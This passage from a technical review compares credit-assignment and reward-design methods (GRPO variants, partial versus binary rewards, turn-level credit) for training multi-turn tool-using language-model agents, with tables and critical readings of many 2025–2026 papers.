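with a separate normalisation for each turn and nothing passed back from later turns. In the shop, let sᵢₜ be the total reward so far.

The table lists separate advantages for turns 1, 2 and 3 where they differ. It uses α = 1 for MT-GRPO and a discount of 0.9 for the pooled returns, and it leaves out GDPO's batch rescaling.

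| Method | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward only | 1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Add, then normalise | 1.67 | −0.19 | −0.56 | −0.93 |
| GDPO | 2.64 | 0.33 | −0.88 | −2.08 |
| MT-GRPO | 3.31, 2.73, 1.73 | 1.00, 0.42, −0.58 | −1.00, −1.58, −0.58 | −3.31, −1.58, −0.58 |
| Pooled returns | 1.88, 1.68, 1.46 | 0.09, −0.31, −0.75 | −0.31, −0.75, −0.75 | −0.75 on every turn |
| Improvement only | 0.58, 1.00, 1.73 | 0.58, 1.00, −0.58 | 0.58, −1.00, −0.58 | −1.73, −1.00, −0.58 |

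Every method reinforces A and discourages D, but they treat B, which got everything right except the card, differently. Adding first slightly discourages all of B's turns, including the correct look-ups. GDPO reinforces all of them, including the wrong payment. MT-GRPO and the improvement reward reinforce both look-ups and discourage the payment. The pooled returns reinforce the first look-up only slightly and discourage the second.

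MT-GRPO sums forward, so C's first turn gets −1.00 because of what happened afterwards, even though the agent fetched the right order in that turn. The improvement reward gives the turn +0.58, the same as A's first turn.

Other papers use these names for different algorithms. In *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026), MT-GRPO has no step rewards. It copies the final reward to every turn and normalises over turns, so a failed rollout with 15 turns lowers the mean more than one with five. Ding's and Shen's teams both call their methods GTPO, but one discounts future rewards and the other ignores them.

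### Does separate normalisation help?

GDPO addresses the loss of information that occurs when GRPO adds rewards together before normalizing them. Suppose a group has two rollouts, each scored on two yes-or-no criteria, and one rollout satisfies neither. GRPO gives the other rollout the same advantage whether it satisfies one criterion or both. GDPO gives it twice as much advantage for satisfying both as for satisfying one.

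Liu and colleagues tested this on tool calling, with one reward for the right format and another for how well the calls matched the correct ones. Over five runs, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model averaged 32.8% accuracy with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO. Its answers were in the correct format 80.7% of the time with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. When the researchers left out the division by the standard deviation instead of using GDPO, the model scored 29.3% and never produced the correct format.

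*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller difference between GDPO and GRPO on programming tasks with seven rewards, including ones for valid syntax, running without errors and passing all tests. Averaged over four benchmarks, the two methods scored within 0.2 points of each other at the three smaller model sizes, and GDPO led by 1.6 points at the largest, 7 billion parameters.

Their own method, CorrGRPO, keeps the sum of the rewards but changes what GRPO divides by. The variance of a sum includes the variance of each reward and the covariance of each pair, so the reward with the largest range mostly determines the result. CorrGRPO replaces these covariances with correlations, which don't depend on range. When only one reward varies in a group, CorrGRPO's denominator is about 1, so the lone shop agent with 0.1 would get an advantage of 0.09 instead of 2.65. CorrGRPO scored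 between 0.8 and 4.2 points higher than GRPO.

Normalising each reward separately erases the weights built into the rewards. If the designer lowered the shop's look-up reward from 0.2 to 0.02, the GDPO and MT-GRPO rows in the table would stay the same. With the summed reward, B would get −0.53, close to the −0.58 it gets with the outcome reward. A designer using GDPO therefore has to apply the weights after normalising.

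Lowering the weight of an easy reward may not stop the model from favouring it. Liu and colleagues trained models to solve mathematics problems correctly in at most 4,000 tokens. With both GRPO and GDPO, the models earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 training steps, while correctness fell at first. Halving the weight of the length reward had little effect on how often a 7-billion-parameter model exceeded the limit.

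Giving the length reward only when the answer was correct worked better. With GDPO, accuracy on the AIME competition problems rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, but the share of overlong answers also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%. This condition makes sense for rewards for style or efficiency, but it would give failed attempts no credit for look-ups.

### When turns don't line up

MT-GRPO compares agents' rewards on the same turn, which is fair only if the agents face the same situation. Suppose three shop agents fetch the order on their first turn, while a fourth asks the customer for the order number and fetches the order on its second. The fourth agent's question gets a score of −1.73 in the first-turn comparison. On the second turn, MT-GRPO compares that agent's order look-up with the other agents' searches for a chair.

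The strict form of MT-GRPO avoids this by drawing several new continuations from the same state at every turn. This takes Gᴷ⁻¹ rollouts for G samples per turn and K turns. Four samples per turn over three turns require 16 rollouts, but eight samples per turn over ten turns require about 134 million. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the method also requires every rollout in a group to have the same number of turns.

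The MT-GRPO experiment had only two turns, a search followed by an answer, so all rollouts shared the starting state and the method needed no extra samples. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model answered 50.1% of trivia questions exactly when trained with MT-GRPO, and 33.5% when trained with GRPO on the sum of the same rewards. With the outcome reward alone, the model stopped using the search tool and scored zero, worse than before training. For longer tasks, the researchers used PPO, whose value model makes the extra samples unnecessary.

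TRIP-Bench lines up turns more naturally. Its agents plan trips for a simulated user who keeps adding and changing requirements. A turn covers one user message and all the tool calls that follow. After each turn, a program checks what share of the current requirements the plan meets. The method normalises a turn only if at least half the rollouts reach it.

Subtracting the previous score matters because each plan keeps most of the previous one. Without the subtraction, an agent that slightly worsens a good plan could outscore one that greatly improves a poor plan. A plan that breaks a basic feasibility rule scores zero, so the next repair would look like a huge improvement. In that case, the method subtracts the best previous score in the group instead.

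Shen and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model in several ways. The loose measure allows a few violations, while the strict one allows none.

| Training | Easy tasks, loose | Easy tasks, strict | Medium tasks, loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, reward for the last turn only | 30% | 4% | 16% |
| Rewards normalised by turn | 32% | 12% | 16% |
| The same, with each requirement's scores also normalised over the conversation | 34% | 10% | 20% |
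| The same, with improvement instead of the score | 35% | 13% | 18% |

Rewarding each turn separately seems to have improved strict success on easy tasks. Rewarding improvement raised two of the three scores and lowered the third, by one to three points each, so its contribution is uncertain.

Pooling all turns, as Ding and colleagues do, avoids the alignment problem because no turn needs a counterpart in another rollout. But it compares first turns, which have all their rewards ahead, with last turns, which have only one left. It also allows much larger advantages. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) calculates that a single value can reach an advantage of 1.5 in a pool of four, but about 14 in a pool of 200 steps. The paper measured advantages of 5 to 9 in agents whose training collapsed with dense rewards for predictions.

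Ding and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems with Python in at most three turns. Failed rollouts could receive a reward of up to 0.5 if their code resembled that of successful rollouts in the same group, so a group without successes received no partial credit. The model averaged 51.3% over five benchmarks, compared with 49.8% for GRPO. In a shorter experiment on two benchmarks, some parts of the method contributed more than others.

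| Training | Average |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 43.9% |
| Rewards for separate turns | 46.2% |
| The same, with a discount of 0.9 | 45.3% |
| The same, with the discount and partial credit for similar code | 46.9% |

Adding the discount alone lowered the score. The paper recommends a discount of 0.9 because it scored 46.9%, compared with 46.2% for a discount of 1, which is no discount. But the no-discount figures are identical to those from the run without partial credit, so the comparison seems to have changed both the discount and the partial credit.

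### Checking whether a step reward predicts success

Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration*, studied what happens when step rewards conflict with the outcome. They trained agents on the airline half of τ-bench, where each task has a list of required tool calls. They first chose the rewards by intuition, including 0.3 for any look-up.

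Training with these rewards lowered a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's success rate on test conversations from 58.0% to 54.0%, whereas training with only the outcome reward raised it to 68.0%. A 4-billion-parameter model's rate fell from 63.8% to 57.3%.

The team then examined 5,952 rollouts to see which kinds of call went with success.

| Kind of call | Successful rollouts | Failed rollouts | First reward | Revised reward |
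|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly matches a required call | 68.4% | 1.3% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Right tool, some arguments right | 54.2% | 45.8% | 0.5 or more | 0.5 or more |
| Look-up | 50.1% | 50.0% | 0.3 | 0 |
| Other change to the database | 1.0% | 2.6% | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Call that returns an error | 12.0% | 88.0% | −0.1 | −0.1 |

The rows appear to mix two measures, since three of them add up to about 100%, but look-ups clearly didn't separate success from failure. The reward for look-ups was meant to encourage them, and on its own it gave them an average advantage of +0.05. Once MT-GRPO added the outcome, the average was −0.65, so training discouraged look-ups instead.

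Iterative reward calibration turns this check into a procedure. After collecting rollouts, it computes the correlation between each kind of call and success. It makes the reward proportional to that correlation, or sets it to zero if the correlation is weak. It then computes the combined advantages, checks that each has the intended sign, and repeats the process if any does not. The team needed two or three rounds. They also changed how the step rewards and the outcome combine:

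Aᵢₜ = N(discounted return from turn t) + 0.3 · N(oᵢ).

The discount of 0.9 and the factor of 0.3 keep the outcome from overwhelming the step rewards on early turns. In a calculation on the recorded rollouts, these values removed every sign conflict. But the larger model reached only 56.5% when trained with this formula and the original rewards.

With calibrated rewards, the larger model reached 69.5% and the smaller one 66.7%, which is 1.5 and 2.1 points higher than with the outcome reward alone. That is three to four more successes in 200 conversations. The smaller model's runs also differed in learning rate and length, so the calibration may not explain its gain.

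The team is similarly cautious about how much damage the first rewards did. It attributes 70% of the 14-point gap between the two larger models to a lower learning rate, 25% to training signal spent on uninformative turns, and only 5% to advantages with the wrong sign. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that conflicting signs were the main problem, although checking for them takes little effort.

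Look-ups are also necessary, but because every airline agent has to make them, they are as common in failures as in successes. Setting their reward to zero is reasonable for a policy that already makes them, but the same check could find a strong correlation with success for a weaker policy that often skips them. An exact match with a required call, at the other end of the table, predicts success so well partly because those calls produce the database state that defines success.

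### A case for the binary reward

*Physics-R1* (Yang, 2026) compared a binary reward with partial credit for physics problems. The binary reward was 1 for a correct final answer. The partial-credit reward added as much as 0.45 for a formatted answer, recognisable units and well-formed fractions, subtracted 0.25 for violating a conservation law, and capped the total at 1.

One worked example has eight attempts at a problem whose answer is 19.6 newtons, four of them correct. Because of the cap, each correct attempt scores 1, while the wrong ones score 0.45, 0.30, 0.25 and 0. With these rewards, each correct attempt has an advantage of +0.96, compared with +1 under the binary reward, so the average gap between correct and wrong attempts hardly narrows.

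The ranking of the wrong attempts is a bigger problem. One that answers 42.0, with units and fractions, gets −0.45. Another answers 19.8, just outside the 1% tolerance, but gets −0.96 because it lacks a fraction. In Yang's measurements, partial credit changed the order of 14.3% of pairs within groups, and 87% of those pairs were two wrong answers.

Yang trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model with each reward and compared the two after 60 steps.

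| Benchmark with open-ended answers | Before training | Binary reward | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhysReason | 23.9% | 32.2% | 23.3% |
| OlympiadBench, physics | 39.3% | 45.4% | 40.5% |
| PhysOlym-A | 8.0% | 25.6% | 19.2% |
| PhysUniBench | 35.3% | 37.0% | 37.7% |

The binary reward did better on three of the four, while partial credit was ahead by at most 0.6 points on multiple-choice questions. The comparison uses one run per reward, so chance may explain some of the differences. With two more binary-reward runs, the standard deviation over the three was 6.4 points on PhysReason but less than 2 on OlympiadBench and PhysOlym-A.

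The ranking of wrong answers explains the result better than Yang's claim that a binary reward gives advantages the largest possible variance. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so advantages have a variance of 1 whenever those rewards differ.

These tasks require a single answer with no tool calls, so the experiment doesn't test rewards for progress over many turns. The extra credit measured how an answer looked, not how much of the problem the model had solved. Yang also removed the about 22% of problems that the model always or never solved. This left few groups in which every attempt had the same final result, where partial credit could have provided a training signal that the final result didn't.

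## Should credit go to the turn where progress appears or to the whole run?

Turn-level rewards add information about progress and also give some turns more credit than others. Zhou and colleagues separated these two effects in *Coverage, Not Targeting*. A graded reward helped when every turn of a rollout shared it, but hurt when only the turn where progress appeared received it. Researchers have nevertheless reported gains from several methods that credit particular turns, mostly in environments where many steps visibly change the state.

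### One batch of rollouts, one update

The main experiment used retail tasks from τ²-bench and the model Qwen3-14B. For each random seed, the untrained model attempted eight tasks six times each. Zhou and colleagues then trained several copies of the model on the same 48 rollouts, each with a different way of assigning credit. They stopped after one policy update because each copy would then collect different rollouts, and the comparison would no longer isolate the effect of credit assignment.

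One copy learned from the binary outcome. The others learned from a graded score, the share of database fields with the right values, which GRPO turned into one advantage per rollout. These copies differed in where that advantage went. For a five-turn shop rollout with an advantage of 1.2, the options look like this:

| Turn | Spread evenly | On the progress turn | On a random turn |
|---|---|---|---|
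| Look up the customer | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Fetch the order | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Find the replacement | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask for confirmation | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Write the exchange | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 |

If the database improves on several turns, progress placement divides the advantage among them in proportion to how much each turn improved it. Random placement, the control, gives the same shares to randomly chosen turns, so the credit is just as concentrated but no longer depends on where progress happened. If crediting the turns that made progress helps, random placement should do worse.

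### Results on the retail tasks

The test score is the share of database fields needing a change that had the right value at the end. It covers four attempts at each of 19 new tasks.

| Reward and placement | Test score | Difference from graded, spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.522 | −0.041 |
| Binary, spread evenly | 0.484 | −0.079 |
| Graded, spread evenly | 0.563 | – |
| Graded in three levels, spread evenly | 0.560 | −0.003 |
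| Graded, on progress turns | 0.510 | −0.053 |
| Graded, on random turns | 0.513 | −0.052 |

The figures average five seeds, except for random placement, which had four and whose difference uses only those four.

Rounding the graded score to 0, 0.5 or 1 kept 96% of its gain over the binary reward, so fine grading added little. The graded score helped mainly because more groups gave a training signal, on average 90% compared with 65% for the binary reward. Training raised the share of tasks the agent solved completely from 36.7% to 40.3% when credit was spread evenly, but lowered it to 34.0% when credit went to the turns where progress appeared.

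The binary reward left the model worse than before training, but this is weak evidence against outcome rewards in general. A single update on 48 rollouts can easily make a model worse, and full training runs with outcome rewards often succeed. One such run, in Modecrua and colleagues' airline experiments, raised success by ten points.

### Why one turn may not be enough

In the retail tasks, progress nearly always appears in the database only at the final write, which comes at the end of a chain of five to eight necessary tool calls. In a sample of 16 successful rollouts, the agent had to look up 72 of the 76 identifiers in the final writes because they weren't in the customer's instructions.

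Placing credit on the turn where progress appears gives those look-ups an advantage of zero, so the update doesn't reinforce them even when the exchange succeeds. Placing credit on a random turn also leaves most of the chain without any. Zhou and colleagues therefore attribute both losses to poor coverage of the necessary steps and consider the choice of turn much less important.

This explanation fits progress placement better than random placement. Over many five-turn rollouts, random placement gives each turn an average of one-fifth of the advantage. Apart from clipping, its average update points in the same direction as the update from spreading 0.24 over every turn, but individual updates are noisier. More rollouts would reduce that noise, but progress placement would still never credit a look-up. Even if the two methods do equally badly after one small batch, they may not do equally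 badly over a full training run.

Spreading credit evenly across the run has a drawback too. *Drowning in Routine* (2026) describes how routine turns add noise to the update without useful signal. If the shop agent exchanges pleasantries for three turns, each of those turns also gets 1.2.

### Verifier information density

Zhou and colleagues summarise the mismatch as verifier information density,

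V_d = k/C,

where C is the number of steps that success depends on and k is the number whose correctness the verifier, the program that checks the result, can reveal separately. In retail, k is 1 and C is 5 to 8, so V_d is between 0.12 and 0.20.

One experiment compared targeted credit with evenly spread credit on an artificial task with 12 turns, some of them necessary. A turn counted only if the agent had also got every earlier necessary turn right. Both methods gave out the same total credit. As V_d rose from 0 to 1, the score with targeted credit minus the score with even credit went from −0.43 to −0.36, −0.27, −0.11 and finally +0.36. Targeted credit began to score higher at a V_d of about 0.81. With chains of four to ten necessary turns, this crossover stayed between 0.75 and 0.91.

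The team found the threshold near 0.8 in this artificial task and didn't reproduce it with a real agent. When they raised V_d for an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model by supplying correct labels for its look-ups, concentrating credit still did no better than spreading it evenly.

A program that checks only the state can't judge a step that changes nothing, so it can't reach a high V_d on most tool tasks. If an exchange takes four look-ups and one write, V_d is at most 0.2. Tool logs, a list of required facts or a judge can raise V_d, but then somebody has to specify which look-ups the task needs.

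### A second benchmark and a second model family

BFCL V3, a benchmark of multi-turn tool use, checks the state after every user request. A typical task reveals two of its five or six necessary steps, so V_d is about 0.4. With the eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and eight seeds, placing credit on the turns where progress appeared gave a solve rate 3.6 points lower than spreading it evenly over the run, and placing it on random turns gave a rate 3.4 points lower than even spreading.

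The team repeated the comparison with ToolACE-2-8B, a tool-use model from the Llama family. Over 32 seeds, progress placement lost 4.8 points, with a 95% interval of 3.3 to 6.3. The effect didn't appear with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. That model completed the necessary chain of calls in only 24% of retail rollouts, compared with about 70% for the 14-billion-parameter model.

The versions in these comparisons also differ in total credit. Even spreading gives the full advantage to every turn, so the five-turn shop rollout gets a total credit of 6, compared with 1.2 in the concentrated versions. A limit on the size of each update keeps even spreading from changing the model more, but longer rollouts still carry more weight under it. Zhou and colleagues therefore ran a 20-seed experiment with ToolACE in which most versions had the same total credit.

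| Where the credit goes | Turns credited | Tasks solved, compared with equal credit on all turns |
|---|---|---|
| The turn with most progress | 1 | −4.8 points |
| Turns where the checker detects progress | about 3 | −1.7 points |
| Random turns | about 3 | −0.3 points |
| All tool calls | 5–6 | +1.0 point |
| All turns, full advantage on each | all | +3.3 points |

Only the last row has a larger total. When totals were equal, putting all the credit on one turn was clearly harmful, but the loss from crediting about three progress turns could be due to chance. Crediting three random turns worked about as well as crediting all turns. The sweep therefore supports only the claim that crediting a single turn is harmful, which is narrower than the claim in the paper's title.

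The retail figures are even less certain. When the team retested four of the evenly trained models under the same settings, their scores changed by +0.061, −0.042, +0.112 and +0.159, which is as much as the effects under study or more. The team therefore tested competing versions together and compared them within each seed. This removes shifts that affect all versions, but not random variation in each version's own attempts. The 95% interval for the gain over the binary reward runs from 0.009 to 0.149. For the score with random placement minus the score with progress placement, it runs from −0.07 to +0.10, so the retail experiment can't rule out a sizeable benefit from choosing the right turn.

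### When many steps change the state

The main evidence for turn-level credit comes from AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps and can complete parts of a task separately. Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ProCredit*, rerun the task's final checks after every turn. Progress Φ is the share of checks passed. The return from turn t is

Gₜ = R + 0.5(Φ_T − Φₜ₋₁),

where R is the outcome reward and Φ_T is the final progress. Each turn thus gets credit for the progress still to come, including progress on that turn. The method subtracts the average return over all the group's turns and adds the result to the ordinary whole-rollout advantage.

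In one example, an agent has to move a wake-up alarm and disable two others. It reads the alarm list, moves the alarm, disables one of the others and then wrongly declares the task complete. Its four turns get advantages of −0.69, −0.69, −0.85 and −1.02. Reading the list doesn't change any alarms, but it gets the same credit as moving the alarm, which avoids the problem of giving look-ups no credit. The false declaration gets the least credit.

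The table shows the share of tasks completed, averaged over three training runs.

| Credit | 4 billion parameters | 9 billion | 35 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome, shared by the whole rollout | 66.3% | 72.8% | 75.0% |
| Outcome and final progress, shared by the whole rollout | 65.4% | 74.8% | 76.4% |
| The same, with turn credit added | 71.5% | 78.2% | 78.7% |

Here evenly spread partial credit had little effect, and the improvement came from turn credit. This conflicts with the retail results less than it seems to, because both studies support giving credit to the steps that lead up to visible progress. Zhou and colleagues also tested crediting turns for later progress, on BFCL with five seeds. This did at least as well as equal credit on all turns, and beat credit on the checker-visible turns by 4.5 points.

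Discounting gives earlier turns less credit for later progress. In ProCredit, a discount of 0.95 lowered the largest model's task completion rate from 78.7% to 65.1%. In groups where every rollout succeeded, the discount nearly always gave the shortest one the most credit, so the agents learned to take fewer turns and failed more of the harder tasks.

The ProCredit experiment had no random-placement control, so it can't show how much of the gain came from crediting the right turns. The turn term also counts the outcome a second time, which gives success more weight than in the second row. A small change, letting each turn's progress credit decline gradually over its tokens, lowered the smallest model's result by 8.3 points, more than the turn credit had added.

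### Did other methods test random placement?

The choice of milestone positions mattered in BEACON, where random milestones brought almost none of the gain of real ones on ALFWorld. But BEACON doesn't concentrate credit on milestone turns. Wang and colleagues found that the average size of the advantage on those turns was only 0.84 times that on other turns. When they rewarded only the turn that reached the milestone, success fell from 91.4% to 81.2%, so the turns leading up to a milestone needed credit too, as the coverage account predicts.

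Jung, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, tested where to place credit using PROVER. A language model picks a short segment of a successful rollout that may have led to the success. The agent then restarts eight times from just before the segment and eight times from just after it. If two of the restarts from before the segment succeed and six of those from after it succeed, each turn in the segment gets an extra 0.5.

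With a four-billion-parameter model, success on ALFWorld was 98.3% when the judge picked the segments and 94.0% when they were random, about the same as GRPO's 93.8%. On WebShop, success was 47.9% with the judge's segments and 42.4% with random ones. The random segments may have done worse partly because they added less total credit, which the experiment didn't control for. On a third benchmark, which tested question answering with search, 62.5% of the judge's segments earned a bonus, compared with 19.5% of the random ones.

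*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) comes closer to a matched control. Its method, GACA, mixes credit for the whole rollout with credit from comparing actions taken in the same situation. It gives the comparisons more weight on turns where the model had assigned its own output a lower probability. Shuffling these weights among the turns of each rollout lowered ALFWorld success from 96.9% to 88.5%. A constant weight close to the average gave 92.4%, so shuffled weights did worse than equal ones. However, the main result comes from one trained model, and the shuffle changed the mixing weights rather than the credit itself.

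| Method | Random-placement control | What happens to the whole-rollout advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Progress placement | Yes | Moves to the progress turns |
| BEACON | Yes, random milestones | Stays on every turn, with segment credit added |
| PROVER | Yes, but random segments earned fewer bonuses | Stays on every turn, with a bonus for one segment |
| GACA | Yes, for the mixing weights | Step credit replaces part or all of it, depending on the turn |
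| ProCredit | No | Stays on every turn, with turn credit added |
| MileGPO | No | Stays on every turn, with step credit added |

BEACON, PROVER, ProCredit and MileGPO all add credit without taking the shared advantage away from other turns, so their gains don't conflict with the finding that moving all of that advantage to one turn is harmful. GACA replaces some of the shared advantage, but a mixture of whole-rollout and step credit did better than whole-rollout credit alone (85.9%) or step credit alone (84.6%).

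Comparing actions also requires situations that recur. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) found that step-level credit improved individual decisions in FrozenLake, a small grid game where rollouts often pass through the same states. Step-level credit didn't consistently improve them on multi-turn programming tasks, where matching states were rare.

In the shop, checking the database after every turn would add almost nothing, because all progress appears at the final write. ProCredit's turn term is therefore the same for every turn up to and including that write, so the method in effect compares whole rollouts. Crediting the useful look-ups would still require the tool log.

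## When does partial credit speed learning, and when does it distort it?

Partial credit speeds learning mainly when the agent almost never completes the task. Once the agent succeeds fairly often, the benefit shrinks or disappears, and the same credit can steer training away from completing the task. The best evidence comes from experiments that change the reward but keep the model, tasks and training method the same.

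### Four rewards for planning a trip

In the TravelPlanner benchmark, an agent searches a database of flights, hotels, restaurants and attractions, then writes an itinerary. A program checks the itinerary against eight commonsense rules, such as not repeating a restaurant, and against the user's requirements, such as a budget. The itinerary succeeds only if it passes every check.

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared four rewards on this task. The dense reward adds up five numbers: the share of commonsense rules met, the share of user requirements met, a point for meeting all the rules, a point for meeting all the requirements, and a point for full success. The category reward adds up only the last three, and the binary reward is just the point for full success. The staged reward uses the dense reward for the first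 two passes through the training data, the category reward for the next two, and the binary reward for the fifth. An itinerary that follows every rule but meets two of four requirements earns 2.5 out of 5 from the dense reward, 1 out of 3 from the category reward and 0 from the binary reward.

The models first imitated 1,198 successful rollouts from a larger model. They then trained with GRPO on 1,000 queries, with a group size of eight. The table shows success on 1,000 test tasks.

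| Model size | After imitation | Dense | Category | Binary | Staged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 6.9% | 33.1% | 30.1% | 33.8% | 34.9% |
| 3 billion | 12.2% | 47.0% | 48.2% | 46.6% | 49.9% |
| 7 billion | 19.7% | 62.8% | 58.9% | 60.9% | 57.0% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that small models need staged rewards and larger ones do better with dense rewards, but the evidence is thin. They report one figure for each pairing of model and reward, with no spread across training seeds, so each is best read as a single run. Even with 1,000 test tasks, the difference between two figures has a 95% margin of error of about four points. Only two gaps in the table exceed that margin: the staged reward's lead over the category reward for the smallest model, and the dense reward's lead over the staged reward for the largest. The results for dense and binary rewards never differ by more than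 two points.

Training seeds add more uncertainty. *Planner-R1* (Zhu, Jiang et al., 2025) had already tested the same kinds of reward on TravelPlanner with five seeds each. With the dense reward, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model averaged 39.9%, with a 95% interval of four to five points either way. That implies a standard deviation of roughly three to six points between single runs, so seeds alone could produce even the 5.8-point gap between dense and staged rewards. The models and starting points differed, so the spread may not be exactly the same.

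The Planner-R1 experiment gave a much clearer result for its smaller model than for its 32-billion-parameter model. The smaller model's training collapsed in all five runs with the binary reward and in three of five with the category reward. The larger model averaged at least 42% with every reward, and its best average, 47% with the staged reward, was not significantly higher than the others.

Different starting success rates probably explain much of the contrast between the two studies. Zhu and colleagues skipped the imitation stage, and their 8-billion-parameter model initially solved no tasks. Wu and colleagues' models started at 7% to 20%, which makes about 44% to 83% of groups informative under the coverage formula. But the 32-billion-parameter model started at 0.6%, which makes about one group in twenty informative, and it still learned from the binary reward. Partial credit is therefore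 more useful when the starting success rate is low, but it is not always necessary.

With the dense reward and longer training, the smaller Planner-R1 model scored 56.4%, close to the larger model's 56.9%. It reached 90% of peak performance with less than a third of the larger model's computation.

The dense reward may also have hurt performance outside travel planning. Wu and colleagues gave their models a Wikipedia search tool and tested them on seven sets of factual questions. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 41.9% before reinforcement learning. After training on travel planning, it averaged 36.7% with the dense reward, 38.7% with the binary reward, 41.1% with the staged reward and 42.9% with the category reward. Wu and colleagues blame overly dense, task-specific rewards for the drop. But the binary reward also lowered the score, and the smallest model did worst with the staged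 reward (16.9%, compared with 24.3% for dense), so density alone doesn't explain the pattern.

### Larger groups on AppWorld

LOOP, a 2025 recipe for training agents on AppWorld's simulated apps, gave partial credit equal to the share of a task's unit tests passed. According to *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026), LOOP combines PPO's clipped update with RLOO's advantages, which leave out GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

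LOOP dropped the hardest training tasks because they seemed to harm training. Its 32-billion-parameter model completed 72.6% of the ordinary test tasks and 47.2% of a harder set that includes unfamiliar apps. Pu and colleagues argue that the only problem with the hard tasks was that too few groups of attempts contained both successes and failures. Their method, CANOPY, keeps these tasks, uses a binary reward, and runs 32 attempts at each of 90 tasks before every update. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained this way scored 86.9% and 67.6% on the same two test sets, the top of the AppWorld leaderboard in February 2026. The base model was newer than LOOP's and the recipe differed in several ways, so these scores don't isolate the effect of the reward.

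The team's ablations come closer to isolating the effect of each setting. Each row below is a new training run with one setting changed, tested with a smaller turn limit than the leaderboard entry.

| Change to CANOPY | Ordinary test tasks | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.5% | – |
| Share of tests passed as the reward | 77.7% | −1.8 |
| Hardest training tasks removed | 73.5% | −6.0 |
| No penalty for moving away from the original model | 72.5% | −7.0 |
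| Groups of 8 instead of 32 | 63.1% | −16.4 |
| Two updates per batch instead of one | 62.1% | −17.4 |

Pu and colleagues ran each version once, and the full run took about 2,690 GPU-hours. They estimate that test noise alone contributes about half a point to each score, and they treat the 1.8-point loss as suggestive only. The loss from smaller groups is too large for test noise to explain, but it reflects both the smaller groups and fewer total rollouts. Over 90 updates, groups of 32 produced 259,200 rollouts, and groups of eight produced a quarter as many. The team didn't equalize the computation by running the smaller groups for longer or on more tasks, and it calls that comparison the most important open check on its main claim.

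The ablation also tests partial credit where it has the least to add, because with 32 attempts per task, groups in which every attempt failed disappeared within about ten updates. Partial credit should help most with groups of eight, but the ablations don't test it there. They suggest that a developer with enough compute for large groups doesn't need partial credit on these tasks, but they don't show whether large groups or partial credit would improve the agent more for the same compute.

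Errors in the environment mattered far more than the choice between these two rewards. Similar runs stalled near 47% before the team stabilized its AppWorld server, and comparable recipes reached 73% to 74% afterwards. With a binary reward, a server crash looks the same as a failed attempt, so before computing advantages, the final system removes rollouts it attributes to server faults.

CANOPY also raised a 9-billion-parameter model from 31.3% to 47.9% on SWE-bench Verified, but its reward was not strictly binary. A wrong patch scored 0, while a crash, a timeout or a missing patch scored −0.2. If 12 of 16 agents submit wrong patches and four submit nothing, GRPO gives the wrong patches an advantage of +0.58 and the missing ones −1.73. The group therefore provides a training signal even though no agent succeeded, but that signal only favors submitting a patch, whether or not it is correct.

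### Why longer tasks favour partial credit

Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025), in *h1*, model a task as a chain of H steps that must all succeed. They measure how much of an update is signal by dividing the squared size of the average gradient by its variance. With an outcome reward, this ratio is proportional to

N × s,

where N is the number of rollouts in the batch and s is the probability of completing the whole chain. If each step succeeds 60% of the time, s is 0.6^H. The batch has to grow in proportion to 1/s, which is about 459 for 12 steps and 211,000 for 24.

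Suppose the developer trains on the first step, then the first two, and so on, adding a step only when the newest one is reliable. For the whole chain to succeed half the time, each step must succeed 94.4% of the time in a 12-step chain and 97.2% in a 24-step one. The agent then usually reaches the step it is learning, and the required batch grows only in proportion to H. Rewarding every correct step has the same effect in this model without changing the tasks. The useful signal comes from the furthest step the agent reaches reliably, which moves along the chain during training.

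Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, reach the same conclusion about outcome rewards and also analyse a partial score shared by the whole rollout. They define the signal-to-noise ratio as the average gradient divided by its standard deviation, so if the ratio falls by a factor of k, offsetting the drop takes k² times as many rollouts. The last column below applies their formulas to a strict chain whose steps each succeed 60% of the time.

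| Reward | Signal-to-noise ratio for n steps | Increase in rollouts when n goes from 12 to 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Full success only | proportional to 0.6^(n/2) | about 459 times |
| Share of steps completed, given to the whole rollout | proportional to 1/√n | 2 times |
| Each step completed, credited to its own turn | roughly constant | none |

If the steps are independent, like a list of separate puzzles, turn-level credit does even better, and its ratio grows with √n. The advantage shrinks when most of the other steps depend on one long run of prerequisites, because most of the credit then arrives together or not at all.

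These exponential gains depend on strong assumptions. In both models, a failed step can't be retried. Motwani and colleagues also assume that each step depends on parameters of its own as well as shared ones, that the agent doesn't forget earlier steps, and that the gradient for a step doesn't shrink too quickly as the agent masters it. Fu and colleagues assume that every step has the same chance of success once its prerequisites are in place, that the steps' gradient noise is independent, and that the checker detects each completed step, which the retail database check doesn't do.

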